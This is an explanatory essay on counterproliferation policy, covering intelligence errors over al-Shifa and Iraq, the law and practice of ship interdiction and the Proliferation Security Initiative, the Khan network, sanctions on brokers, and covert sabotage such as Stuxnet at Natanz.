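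Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes on the NSC staff, initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering an attack. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission he had considered what would happen if the administration spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

After the strike, which killed one man, an intelligence official told reporters that the agencies had seen no commercial products from al-Shifa and that Sudanese soldiers patrolled it. Journalists soon found that the plant did make medicines, which was hardly a secret and which a visitor could have checked. Kroll, an investigations firm hired by the owner's lawyers, reported that the plant had no military guards and no equipment for producing chemicals, and found no evidence linking it to terrorism. Marshall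 (1999), in *US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'*, adds that neither the FBI nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had taken part in the decision.

The soil sample is harder to dismiss, but it has problems too. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests in which a laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2% of it after five days. The CIA's sample reportedly waited a month for analysis, so a positive result would suggest that the soil originally contained a lot of EMPTA or that the sample was stored carefully. EMPTA breaks down into a compound called EMPA, which probably lasts for years. European laboratories found neither chemical in samples from the ruins. The plant's owner had commissioned that study, so its findings call for some caution, but the US government could have settled the matter by allowing an independent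 analysis of its own sample. Human Rights Watch records that it refused.

Clinton, Berger and others continued to defend the strike. The New York Review of Books describes testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, as partial corroboration that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. This gives the strike's defenders some support, but it concerns the city rather than the factory the missiles hit. The 9/11 Commission knew of no independent evidence supporting the CIA's judgement of the plant.

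### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's most authoritative intelligence assessments, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It also said Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons and 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. After the American invasion of 2003, investigators found that all of this was wrong. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong".

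The commission attributed the error partly to analysts' determination not to underestimate Iraq again, as they had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 war. Throughout the 1990s they assumed that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons, and his obstruction of inspectors seemed to prove it. The commission thought this assumption was reasonable, but criticised analysts for coming to treat it as fact. They accepted weak supporting evidence, explained away contrary evidence, and never told readers how little they knew.

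Much of the error came from two pieces of evidence. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for conventional rockets, but most agencies decided they were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission blamed a failure to do proper technical analysis, and Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* notes that analysts also made simple numerical mistakes. The biological weapons estimate depended mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, and the WMD Commission found that he had invented his story.

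The president's daily briefings were worse than the October estimate. They repeated the same few sources under dramatic headlines, which gave the impression that many reports agreed. The weapons specialists also did not seriously ask whether Saddam was bluffing, or had suspended his programmes until sanctions ended. The commission thought that asking those questions could have brought them closer to the truth.

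The commission found no case in which political pressure changed an analyst's judgement, but it did find a climate that discouraged scepticism. It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding doesn't show that they used it properly.

### Which way do estimates usually err?

In a study published in 2014, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tested whether Iraq was an exception (*Misunderestimation*, from 2006, is an early version). They compared American estimates with what later became known about 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to acquire nuclear weapons. Overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. The main causes were related to policy, though culture and organisation also contributed. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery sees Iraq's missing weapons as part of a pattern going back decades, and thinks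 the pattern is dangerous because it can lead to rash decisions.

Other research gives a more mixed picture. An article in Good Authority, based on archival work on American, British and German intelligence, describes both surprise discoveries of weapons programmes and episodes of "overblown proliferation panic". In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct, and accuracy improved sharply after the failures of the late 1950s.

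These results conflict partly because the question has several parts. An estimate can be right about a government's intentions but wrong about its progress, and accuracy can vary from year to year. The same agencies can also do badly on one country and well on another. The WMD Commission, which was very critical of their work on Iraq, found that they had assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes correctly and had penetrated the Khan network. A policymaker therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every estimate is too high.

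### How sure does a government need to be?

Even accurate analysts will raise many false alarms if real weapons sites are rare. Suppose they examine 1,000 suspected sites, of which 5%, or 50, are real. They correctly flag 90% of the real sites and wrongly flag 10% of the innocent ones. That gives 45 real sites and 95 innocent ones on the list, so the chance that a flagged site is real is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

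A second, independent method with the same accuracy would flag about 40 of the 45 real sites and 10 of the 95 innocent ones, so a site flagged by both methods would have an 81% probability of being real. If the second method merely repeats the first one's report, as probably happened with al-Shifa, the probability stays at 32%.

Whether 32% is enough depends on the action. If B is the harm that acting against a real target would prevent, and C is the harm of acting against an innocent one, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the target is real is above C / (B + C). Suppose that C is a quarter of B for the arrest of a suspected broker, because a court will test the evidence and can release the suspect. The threshold is then 20%. If C is four times B for a bombing, which can kill people and start a war, the threshold is 80%. On these invented figures, a single flag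 would justify the arrest, though the law may require more, and even two independent flags would barely justify the bombing.

Berger's thought about the subway amounts to making B very large. That lowers the threshold, but it can justify attacking almost anything if nobody asks how likely the attack is to prevent the harm. As McCarthy's advice suggests, the formula also ignores that a government can often wait and collect more evidence. At Al Kibar there was little time left to wait, but the evidence was much better.

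The facts a government needs differ as well:

| Action | What intelligence has to establish | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | That a programme probably exists | Embarrassment, and less credibility next time |
| Stopping a ship | Which ship and container, and where the cargo is now | A dispute with the ship's owner and government |
| Arrest | What a named person did, with evidence a court can hear | The court can release the suspect |
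| Air strike | What the building is, who is inside and how it is defended | Deaths and possibly war |

### Signs that an estimate is going wrong

Several of the warning signs in these cases were visible before anyone knew the answer:

- **Reports that agree share a source.** Counting reports is useless until someone has traced each one to its origin.
- **Claims reach policymakers but later doubts don't.** Between the October 2002 estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, CIA officials had new reasons to distrust Curveball and failed to pass them on.
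- **No result counts against the theory.** After the search of the Yin He, some officials still insisted that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them.
- **The reasons change while the conclusion stays the same.** Attorney General Janet Reno, who had doubts about al-Shifa, recalled that the "premise kept shifting".
- **One level of confidence covers several claims.** "High confidence" in a reactor says little about a bomb, which is why the four separate ratings for Al Kibar were useful.
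- **Analysts sound surer than their record justifies.** *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found that they were as prone to overconfidence as the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

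## Stopping shipments, prosecuting suppliers and cutting off money

A government that learns of a sale to a weapons programme can stop the goods in transit, arrest or penalise the people who arranged the sale, or block the payment. These measures cost much less than bombing a factory. Nearly all of them need help from abroad, because the ship may fly Panama's flag, the broker may live in China, and the money may pass through a bank in Malaysia.

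### Who may stop a ship

A cargo is easiest to stop in port, where a foreign merchant ship is subject to local law and customs officers can open its containers and seize whatever that law forbids. In *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Nikitin (2018) describes a "broken tail-light scenario" in which officials look for any legal reason to stop a suspect cargo, much as a police officer might use a faulty light to pull over a driver suspected of something worse. The method fails if the port state has no law against the cargo, a gap that the Security Council tried to close with Resolution 1540.

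On the high seas, normally only the flag state, the country that registered a ship, has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent in only five situations, according to Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper*. There must be reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or secretly has the same nationality as the warship. The list doesn't include carrying missiles or centrifuges, or breaking sanctions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area*, a 2026 legal analysis, concludes that one country's sanctions don't by themselves entitle it to board another country's ships.

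The usual solution is to ask the flag state for permission. More than 70% of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than the owner's, often to save on taxes and wages or to avoid regulation. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the most registered tonnage. Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed ship-boarding agreements with these three and eight other countries. Under a typical agreement, the flag state has two hours to refuse an American request. Permission to board doesn't always include permission to take the cargo.

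The 2005 protocol to the main treaty on terrorism at sea also relies on consent. It binds only the states that join it, which must make it a crime to transport WMD materials and delivery systems. It sets out a procedure for boarding suspect ships, but the flag state can refuse a boarding.

Ships without a nationality are an important exception because smugglers often forge or change registrations. The North Korean ship Wise Honest had papers from both North Korea and Sierra Leone, and a UN panel of experts judged that this made it stateless. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* points out that UN sanctions have increased the number of such ships. The sanctions forbid other countries to register vessels that North Korea controls, so those vessels have fewer places to register.

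The Law of the Sea Convention forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registration has really changed, so a captain can't gain a new flag's protection simply by choosing one during a chase. When American forces approached the tanker Bella 1, its crew refused to let them board and fled across the Atlantic. According to the Lowy Institute, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull along the way and claimed Russian registration. American forces boarded the tanker near Iceland in January 2026.

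The law is less clear about what a navy may do after boarding a stateless ship. The United States seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela in December 2025, after Guyana confirmed that the ship was falsely flying the Guyanese flag. According to Just Security, the boarding was lawful, but the legality of the seizure is unsettled. On one view, a stateless ship comes under the law of whichever country boards it. Some governments instead limit the boarding country's authority to matters such as seaworthiness and fishing.

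The Security Council can give states wider powers, but has done so cautiously. Early American drafts of Resolution 1540 called on states to interdict WMD shipments. China objected, and the final text calls only for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Resolution 1874, passed after North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, went further. It called on flag states to allow inspections at sea, and required any that refused to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection. Valencia notes in *Interdiction* that the resolution did not authorise force. If the ship ignored both requests, a foreign navy could only report it to the Council's sanctions committee.

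Government ships on non-commercial service are immune from boarding. A state can therefore protect a sensitive cargo by carrying it itself, as Pakistan reportedly did in 2002, when one of its military transport planes collected missiles in North Korea.

### The So San and the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. The ship was bound from North Korea to Yemen with 15 Scud-type missiles, 15 warheads and chemicals for the missiles' fuel. Nikitin describes it as a North Korean ship, but says the boarding was legal because no vessel of that name appeared in North Korea's registry. NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* instead describes it as a Cambodian-registered ship flying no flag.

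Yemen said the missiles belonged to it. No country involved in the sale belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, and no law forbade the purchase. The intelligence had been right and the boarding was lawful, but nobody had the authority to keep the cargo. Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy more from North Korea, and the United States let the ship go.

The So San affair helped prompt the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President Bush announced in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Governments that join endorse a Statement of Interdiction Principles, which is not legally binding. They agree to stop WMD-related shipments where their own laws allow, share information, strengthen those laws, and seriously consider letting other countries board ships that fly their flag. Eleven countries took part at first, and 112 had endorsed the principles by March 2024.

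Much of the work of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is rehearsal. Military, police, customs and legal experts from 21 countries meet to plan exercises. In October 2009, about 2,000 people from 19 countries, with 18 ships and eight aircraft, practised intercepting a merchant ship off Singapore. They then sent it to port for civilian officers to search. The exercises continue, and the initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists one held in France in 2025.

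Nikitin is not sure the PSI would have changed the outcome for the So San. The initiative creates no new legal powers, and Yemen's purchase would still have been legal. Its main advantage is speed, because an official who needs permission in the middle of the night knows whom to call, and the person who answers has practised the procedure.

Membership in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) matters less than one might expect. Indonesia refused to join in 2006, arguing that the PSI violated the law of the sea, but in April 2018 it detained the Wise Honest, which was carrying 25,500 tons of North Korean coal. It also received information from an unnamed country about where the coal was going. CSIS uses the case to ask whether the PSI is much more than a useful discussion forum. Belize, by contrast, was a member when it gave the United States permission to board the Belize-flagged ship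 Light in 2011.

### Two boardings on the way to Iran

In November 2025 American special operations forces boarded a ship several hundred miles from Sri Lanka and seized goods on their way from China to Iran. Faucon and Seligman's *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (2025) describes the goods as dual-use items suitable for conventional weapons, bound for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The Americans destroyed the cargo, and Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China* reports that they let the ship continue. ANI's *US raids cargo ship travelling from China to Iran* (2025) adds that American forces had not intercepted cargo on this route for several years.

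Releasing the ship limited the dispute with its owner and flag state. Destroying the cargo prevented Iran from recovering it, but also left outsiders unable to check the American account. In the Yin He case, a public search had at least shown that the accusation was wrong.

The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* argues that the boarding was consistent with Security Council Resolution 1929, which came back into force with other UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. The resolution is a weaker basis than this suggests, because it provides for inspections on the high seas with the flag state's consent, and China and Russia deny that the sanctions have returned. The boarding's legality therefore depends mostly on which country's flag the ship was flying and whether that country consented.

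During an armed conflict, a country may capture merchant ships that fly the enemy's flag and stop neutral ships carrying military goods to the enemy. On 19 April 2026, during a ceasefire in the American and Israeli war with Iran, the US Navy seized the Iranian container ship Touska in the Gulf of Oman. Maritime security sources said it was probably carrying items with military uses (Saul, *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use, US sources say*, 2026). The head of Iran's state shipping line said it was carrying medicines, including some for dialysis patients. He also accused the Americans of striking the engine room and taking 28 crew members hostage, and promised to sue (Xinhua, *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce*, 2026).

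If the war was still legally under way, the ship's Iranian flag was enough to justify its capture, whatever the containers held. Jason Chuah, a law professor quoted in PBS's *U.S. forces board a sanctioned oil tanker without incident*, said Washington seemed to regard the conflict as continuing, while Iran regarded the ceasefire as a pause in all hostile acts. He thought the law was unclear.

### The Khan network

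Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and built up a network of foreign suppliers for the country's bomb programme. He later used many of the same people to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya, B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian factory to make some of the parts, while engineers and workshops in Europe and South Africa supplied others. Each company could treat its order as ordinary precision engineering, and a licensing officer in any one country saw only a small part of the project.

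The CIA and British intelligence infiltrated this network over several years, as the CIA's director, George Tenet, disclosed in February 2004. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised work at the Malaysian factory, later said he had passed information to the CIA. Arresting the first broker would warn the others that somebody had talked, so a government with this kind of access may wait in order to identify more of the network. But the network keeps selling in the meantime, and Khan's customers continued to receive help while the agencies watched.

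The agencies acted in October 2003, when they knew which ship was carrying Malaysian parts from Dubai to Libya. The ship, the BBC China, belonged to a German company. By Nikitin's account, the United States asked the company to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto after it passed through the Suez Canal. Nobody had to board it by force at sea. The search missed a container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. By then Libya had renounced its weapons programmes, and it reported the delivery to the IAEA.

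The seizure was probably one of several reasons Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. Ford, who worked on the case, says it led directly to the renunciation, but Libya had approached Britain about the programmes in March, seven months before the seizure, and wanted relief from sanctions. Ford's more modest term, "catalyst", fits these dates better. Once the Americans had the centrifuge parts, Libyan negotiators could no longer deny that the nuclear programme existed or expect to receive the rest of their order.

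The network collapsed, but its members got off lightly:

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistan | Head of the network | Televised confession and presidential pardon in 2004; house arrest until 2009 |
| B.S.A. Tahir, Dubai and Malaysia | Organiser and middleman | Detention without trial in Malaysia from 2004 to 2008 |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Supplier of equipment | Sentence of five and a half years in 2008 |
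| Gerhard Wisser, South Africa | Supplier of equipment | Suspended sentence after a guilty plea in 2007 |
| Urs and Marco Tinner, Switzerland | Engineer and supplier | Sentences of about four years or less in 2012, which they had already served in custody |

Pakistan regarded Khan as a national hero and never let foreign investigators question him. In the Tinner case, the Swiss government destroyed many of the files, which included weapon designs, before the trial. The CIA also had reasons to keep its relationship with the Tinners out of court. Secret sources work well for finding a network, but prosecutors need witnesses and documents that a defendant can challenge.

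The short sentences mostly failed as punishment. Exposure did more than the sentences to shut the business down, because the suppliers had lost their anonymity, their main customer and Khan. But a short sentence is a weak warning to the next supplier, especially when the profits are large.

### Undercover purchases and extradition

Investigators can get evidence usable in court by taking part in the deal. An agent may pose as a seller and record the buyer's requests. In other cases, the manufacturer cooperates and ships a harmless version of the item, which investigators follow to its destination.

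In 2003, Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, tried to buy 200 triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These are fast electrical switches that hospitals use in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. A hospital needs only a few. After an informant warned American officials, the manufacturer disabled the first batch before shipping it. Investigators followed the package from the United States to South Africa and on to Pakistan. They arrested Karni when he flew to Denver on 1 January 2004, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

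His customer stayed in Pakistan, where American police couldn't arrest him. A suspect can be extradited, or handed over to another country, only if the country he is in agrees. Prosecutors therefore often keep an indictment secret and wait for the suspect to travel. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen who had supplied Iran with pressure gauges used in uranium enrichment, flew to London in February 2014. British police arrested him at the airport, Britain extradited him that December, and he was later sentenced to nine years in prison. China doesn't extradite its own citizens, so Cheng would probably have remained free if he had stayed there.

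Undercover work also tends to catch careless people. Someone who buys from strangers by email is much easier to deceive than someone who has used the same three suppliers for 20 years.

### Blacklists and proliferation finance

Governments can penalise a supplier they can't arrest. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names companies and people who may not receive specified American goods without a licence. It now includes many Chinese buyers of AI chips. The Treasury's sanctions list is harsher, because it freezes the property of those on it and bars Americans from almost all business with them. Foreign banks usually avoid anyone on the Treasury's list too, for fear of losing access to the American market.

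Honest exporters can easily check a blacklist, but a blacklisted supplier can quickly register another company. Many governments therefore also have "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that it is for a weapons programme. Ford wants busy trans-shipment ports, where cargo changes ships on its way to another country, to make fuller use of these controls.

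Governments also try to cut off proliferation finance, which means raising, moving or providing money for a weapons programme or its suppliers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to freeze without delay the funds of people and companies that the Security Council has listed for WMD proliferation. Since 2020 it has also expected banks to assess whether customers might evade those sanctions. That is hard to judge from payment records. A bank may see that a trading company in Dubai paid an invoice for industrial valves but not know what the valves are for.

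The dollar gives the United States unusual leverage. When a buyer in Iran pays a seller in China in dollars, the transfer usually passes through accounts at banks in New York. American law applies there, so investigators can demand the records and courts can seize the money.

Sometimes no one can tell which measure worked. In the summer of 2009 an American destroyer followed the North Korean freighter Kang Nam 1, which seemed to be taking banned cargo to Myanmar, until it returned home. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, credited the new Security Council resolution. Others suspected that an American envoy had persuaded Malaysia to block the payment, and that Myanmar then sent the ship back. At least three ports had also refused it entry. Valencia mentions another theory, that North Korea sent the ship as bait to embarrass Washington.

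Sanctions on Iran's state shipping line, IRISL, have a less encouraging record. The US Treasury blacklisted it and 18 affiliates in September 2008, partly hoping that insurers would drop it. Its ships were still carrying Chinese chemicals for missile fuel to Iran in 2025. Calabrese (2026), in *The 'Navalization' of Economic Warfare Sees Trade Routes Become Zones of Force*, argues that Iran, Russia and others have learned to work around Western banks and insurers by obscuring who owns their ships, changing flags often and transferring cargo between ships at sea. He cites an estimate that this "shadow fleet" has nearly 1,000 tankers, about 17–18.5% of the world's tanker capacity. As financial pressure has weakened, governments have returned to boarding ships.

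### Li Fangwei and the Jin Hye

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a Chinese broker who supplied Iran with metals, equipment and components for ballistic missiles. The US Treasury blacklisted his company in 2006, and New York prosecutors charged him in 2009 with using false names to move payments through American banks. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged him again and seized nearly $7 million from accounts that Chinese banks held in the United States. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest.

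American diplomats also raised his case with Beijing for more than a decade. In November 2018 Ford said that Li was still supplying Iran, and that his goods had helped make its missiles more accurate, longer-ranged and more lethal. The sanctions may have made his business slower or more expensive, though outsiders can't easily measure that. They did not stop it, because Li could stay in China, which declined to act against him.

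In December 2017, somebody photographed the Jin Hye, a ship registered in Sierra Leone, alongside another vessel in the East China Sea. The other vessel's operator had painted a false name, home port and identification number on it and covered its North Korean flag, but American analysts identified it as the Chon Ma San. Security Council resolutions prohibit ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels. These transfers bring in money for the country's weapons programmes.

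According to Ford, the United States gave its evidence to the Security Council's North Korea sanctions committee, which blacklisted both ships. UN members then had to bar the ships from their ports, and Sierra Leone had to remove the Jin Hye from its registry. Ford says American teams also persuaded other governments to withdraw the ship's safety certificate, end its insurance and close the companies that owned and managed it, and that some of those governments arrested the managers.

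The two cases differ mostly in jurisdiction. The Jin Hye needed a flag, an insurer, a safety certificate and access to ports, all of which came from places willing to cooperate, while Li depended mainly on China. Ford describes the ruin of one ship but gives no figures on whether North Korea's illegal trade fell, and another ship could have taken its place.

### Delay and denial

Suppose a weapons programme needs 20 shipments, and each has a 10% chance of seizure. The chance that all of them get through is

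0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. That makes interdiction look powerful, since the plan will fail 88% of the time if the buyer gets only one attempt at each shipment. But a buyer who can reorder needs on average only

20 / 0.9 ≈ 22

attempts to receive all 20. There is a 97% chance that 25 will be enough.

The buyer loses time as well as goods. Suppose it sends all 20 shipments at once and needs six months to replace each one it loses.

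| Chance of seizing each shipment | Chance that all 20 arrive at the first attempt | Average attempts needed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 22 | 6½ months |
| 30% | Less than 0.1% | 29 | 15 months |
| 50% | About one in a million | 40 | 28 months |

Even a 50% seizure rate, probably far higher than governments achieve at sea, delays this buyer by only a little over two years. But if five of the 20 shipments cannot be replaced if seized, a 10% seizure rate gives a 41% chance that at least one of the five never arrives. Governments should therefore use their best intelligence to stop items with few makers and long waiting times, and let ordinary steel and pumps through if stopping them would expose a source.

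Iran's missile fuel is an example of goods that a buyer can replace. In 2025 two IRISL ships brought 58 containers of sodium perchlorate from China. Manufacturers turn it into ammonium perchlorate, which makes up about 70% of the fuel in most of Iran's solid-fuelled missiles. Many people believe this consignment caused the explosion that devastated the port of Bandar Abbas that April. The Maritime Executive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Iran then ordered another 185 containers, enough for about 800 missiles.

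The calculation treats shipments as independent, but one seizure can reveal the broker, the bank and the factory, which raises the risk to every later order. The seizure on the BBC China did more damage this way than through the loss of its cargo. But buyers also adapt. Valencia notes that, with North Korea's own ships under close watch, its weapons were more likely to travel by air or under other countries' flags.

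A delay is worth the effort if a government can use the time, for example to negotiate, tighten a control or wait for a change of leadership. Otherwise the buyer gets the same goods later.

### Criticisms

Critics have complained from the start that the public can't tell whether the PSI works. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, claimed 11 successful interdictions in nine months. A year later one of her officials put the number at more than 30, and by 2009 the figure was at least 50. Hardly any details have appeared. Nikitin points out that many of these interdictions might have happened without the PSI, and that a rising number could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. Some officials counted the best-known case, the BBC China, as a PSI success, but John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state at the time, said it was a separate operation.

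Ford replies that publicity would expose sources and embarrass foreign partners. He would rather have smugglers blame bad luck, or one another, when a deal collapses. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a case, but officials could still have agreed on how to measure success and reported the results to Congress in secret. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended such measures in 2006 and was still asking for better ones in 2012.

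Valencia also accuses the United States of double standards. North Korea's rocket launch in 2009 drew international condemnation, while South Korea's launch a few months later drew little criticism, though its technology could also carry a warhead. This example has a legal answer, because the Security Council had banned North Korea's ballistic missile activity but not South Korea's. The American nuclear deal with India is harder to defend, because it let a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty buy foreign uranium for its power stations and keep more of its own for bombs.

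Some selectivity is unavoidable with dual-use goods. An official can't judge a shipment of pressure gauges without considering who ordered them, and that judgment is partly political. Valencia proposes giving these decisions to a neutral body within the UN. This would make them more legitimate but slower, and China would have been unlikely to approve the seizure of Chinese goods near Sri Lanka.

The legal objections have grown stronger as boardings have become more common. Calabrese warns that governments are stretching narrow exceptions, especially statelessness, to enforce their own sanctions, with no shared tribunal to settle disputes. Other countries can copy the method. Iran has seized a tanker on grounds of national security, and China uses fisheries protection and anti-smuggling laws to justify its patrols in the South China Sea. The United States is also in a weak position to criticize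 others over the Law of the Sea Convention, because it has never ratified the treaty. Its Joint Chiefs of Staff urged the Senate to approve ratification in 2007, partly because they thought it would help the PSI.

Boarding a ship with its flag state's consent avoids most of these problems, but some risk of escalation remains. North Korea warned that it would treat South Korea's entry into the PSI as an act of war, but no war followed when South Korea joined in May 2009. Stopping a ship is much more provocative than joining a partnership, however. President Trump's national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, and defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly argued over whether boarding North Korean vessels on the high seas might start a conflict.

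## Covert sabotage of weapons programmes

Police and customs officers can't reach a broker who stays in China or an enrichment plant inside Iran. A government that wants to stop them without open force can try sabotage, which means secretly disrupting a programme from within. The government may damage equipment before delivery, interfere with the computers that run a plant, or kill the people who work there.

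One advantage of sabotage over bombing is that it is easier to deny. Saboteurs have to get in unnoticed, and although the target usually discovers the damage eventually, it may be unable to prove who caused it, which gives it less reason to retaliate. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, add that even a victim with strong suspicions may keep quiet, because a public accusation creates pressure to respond.

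Sabotage can also make people distrust their own equipment. Every weapons programme has faulty parts, missed deadlines and quarrels, so if a saboteur adds to them, engineers can't tell whether a failure was caused by an enemy, a supplier or themselves. They may stop working machines to check them, or start suspecting one another, which can delay the programme more than the original damage did.

The need for secrecy also limits what sabotage can achieve. An operation small enough to stay hidden is often too small to matter, and a larger one is more likely to be noticed in time to be stopped. Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage rarely works alone and is most useful in support of sanctions, diplomacy or military action.

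### Three methods

Tampering with supplies needs no agent inside the target country. In the 1970s Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it was in a French port. Iraq still got its reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. In a milder version of the method, an American manufacturer shipped disabled spark gaps to Asher Karni, both to produce evidence and to deny him working ones.

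A cyberattack can damage machines that the attacker never touches, but only if the attacker knows in detail how they work. Killing scientists frightens their colleagues and removes knowledge that may exist nowhere else, but it is the hardest method to pass off as an accident.

### Stuxnet

By the mid-2000s Iran was preparing to enrich uranium at Natanz, Israel was pressing for an air strike, and American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. President Bush wanted a "third option" between bombing the plant and doing nothing, according to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025). This led to an American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, which President Obama later accelerated. Its main weapon, later known as Stuxnet, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

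The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by an employee who didn't know it was infected. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them shook apart. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the operators were meanwhile looking at old recordings of normal readings.

The attackers wanted to do damage slowly. An earlier version of the worm, active by late 2007, closed valves in only six of a module's 18 cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that this could have broken many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. One participant later told reporters that destroying many centrifuges at once would not have looked like incompetence. The deception worked for a while,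 and Iranian officials dismissed scientists and temporarily shut down large blocks of centrifuges.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. The machines were IR-1s, up to 10% of which could fail in an ordinary year. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found the damage concentrated in the second module that Iran had built. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of that module's 18 cascades.

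The three analysts, at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation. The speeds written into the worm matched those of the IR-1 centrifuge, and bad parts would not easily explain why the machines had run well for months before failing. But nobody outside Iran could confirm that Natanz used the control equipment the worm searched for. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

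### The effect on enrichment

The IAEA's inspection reports allow a better test than the count of broken machines. These are the numbers of cascades that were enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant, taken from Albright and colleagues and, for 2011, from Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*:

| Date | Cascades enriching |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | 28 |
| November 2009 | 24 |
| January 2010 | 23 |
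| May 2010 | 24 |
| August 2010 | 23 |
| February 2011 | 31 |

The plant's expansion clearly stalled for about a year, but its output kept rising. Jones calculates that in early 2011 Iran was making about 90 kg of 3.5% enriched uranium a month, 60% more than in 2009. Much of the increase came between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges were apparently breaking and Iran was running fewer cascades.

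In February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of Natanz but "did not stop it or even delay" the build-up of low-enriched uranium. It also thought the loss of centrifuges might matter more than it seemed. As Iran Times reported, the institute estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had deployed 9,000 and lost perhaps another 1,000 in routine operation, so losing a further 1,000 to Stuxnet would take between a fifth and a half of what remained. The shortage was probably less serious than the institute feared, because the number of operating centrifuges kept growing until Iran agreed to an interim freeze in November 2013.

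Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London doubts that Stuxnet set Iran back at all. Her paper *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the worm may even have helped Iran. In her view, it exposed weaknesses that Iran could fix and let other governments believe that the programme was in trouble while enrichment continued. But she allows, in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate". So although rising output rules out the claim by Kaspersky Lab, a security company, that Stuxnet may have set Iran back five years or more, it doesn't rule out a delay of some months.

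In 2013 the political scientist Jon Lindsay used Stuxnet to dispute a popular theory that the internet favours weak states over strong ones and attackers over defenders. Stuxnet took two technically advanced states years of work, and he thought it had at best temporarily slowed Iran's nuclear programme.

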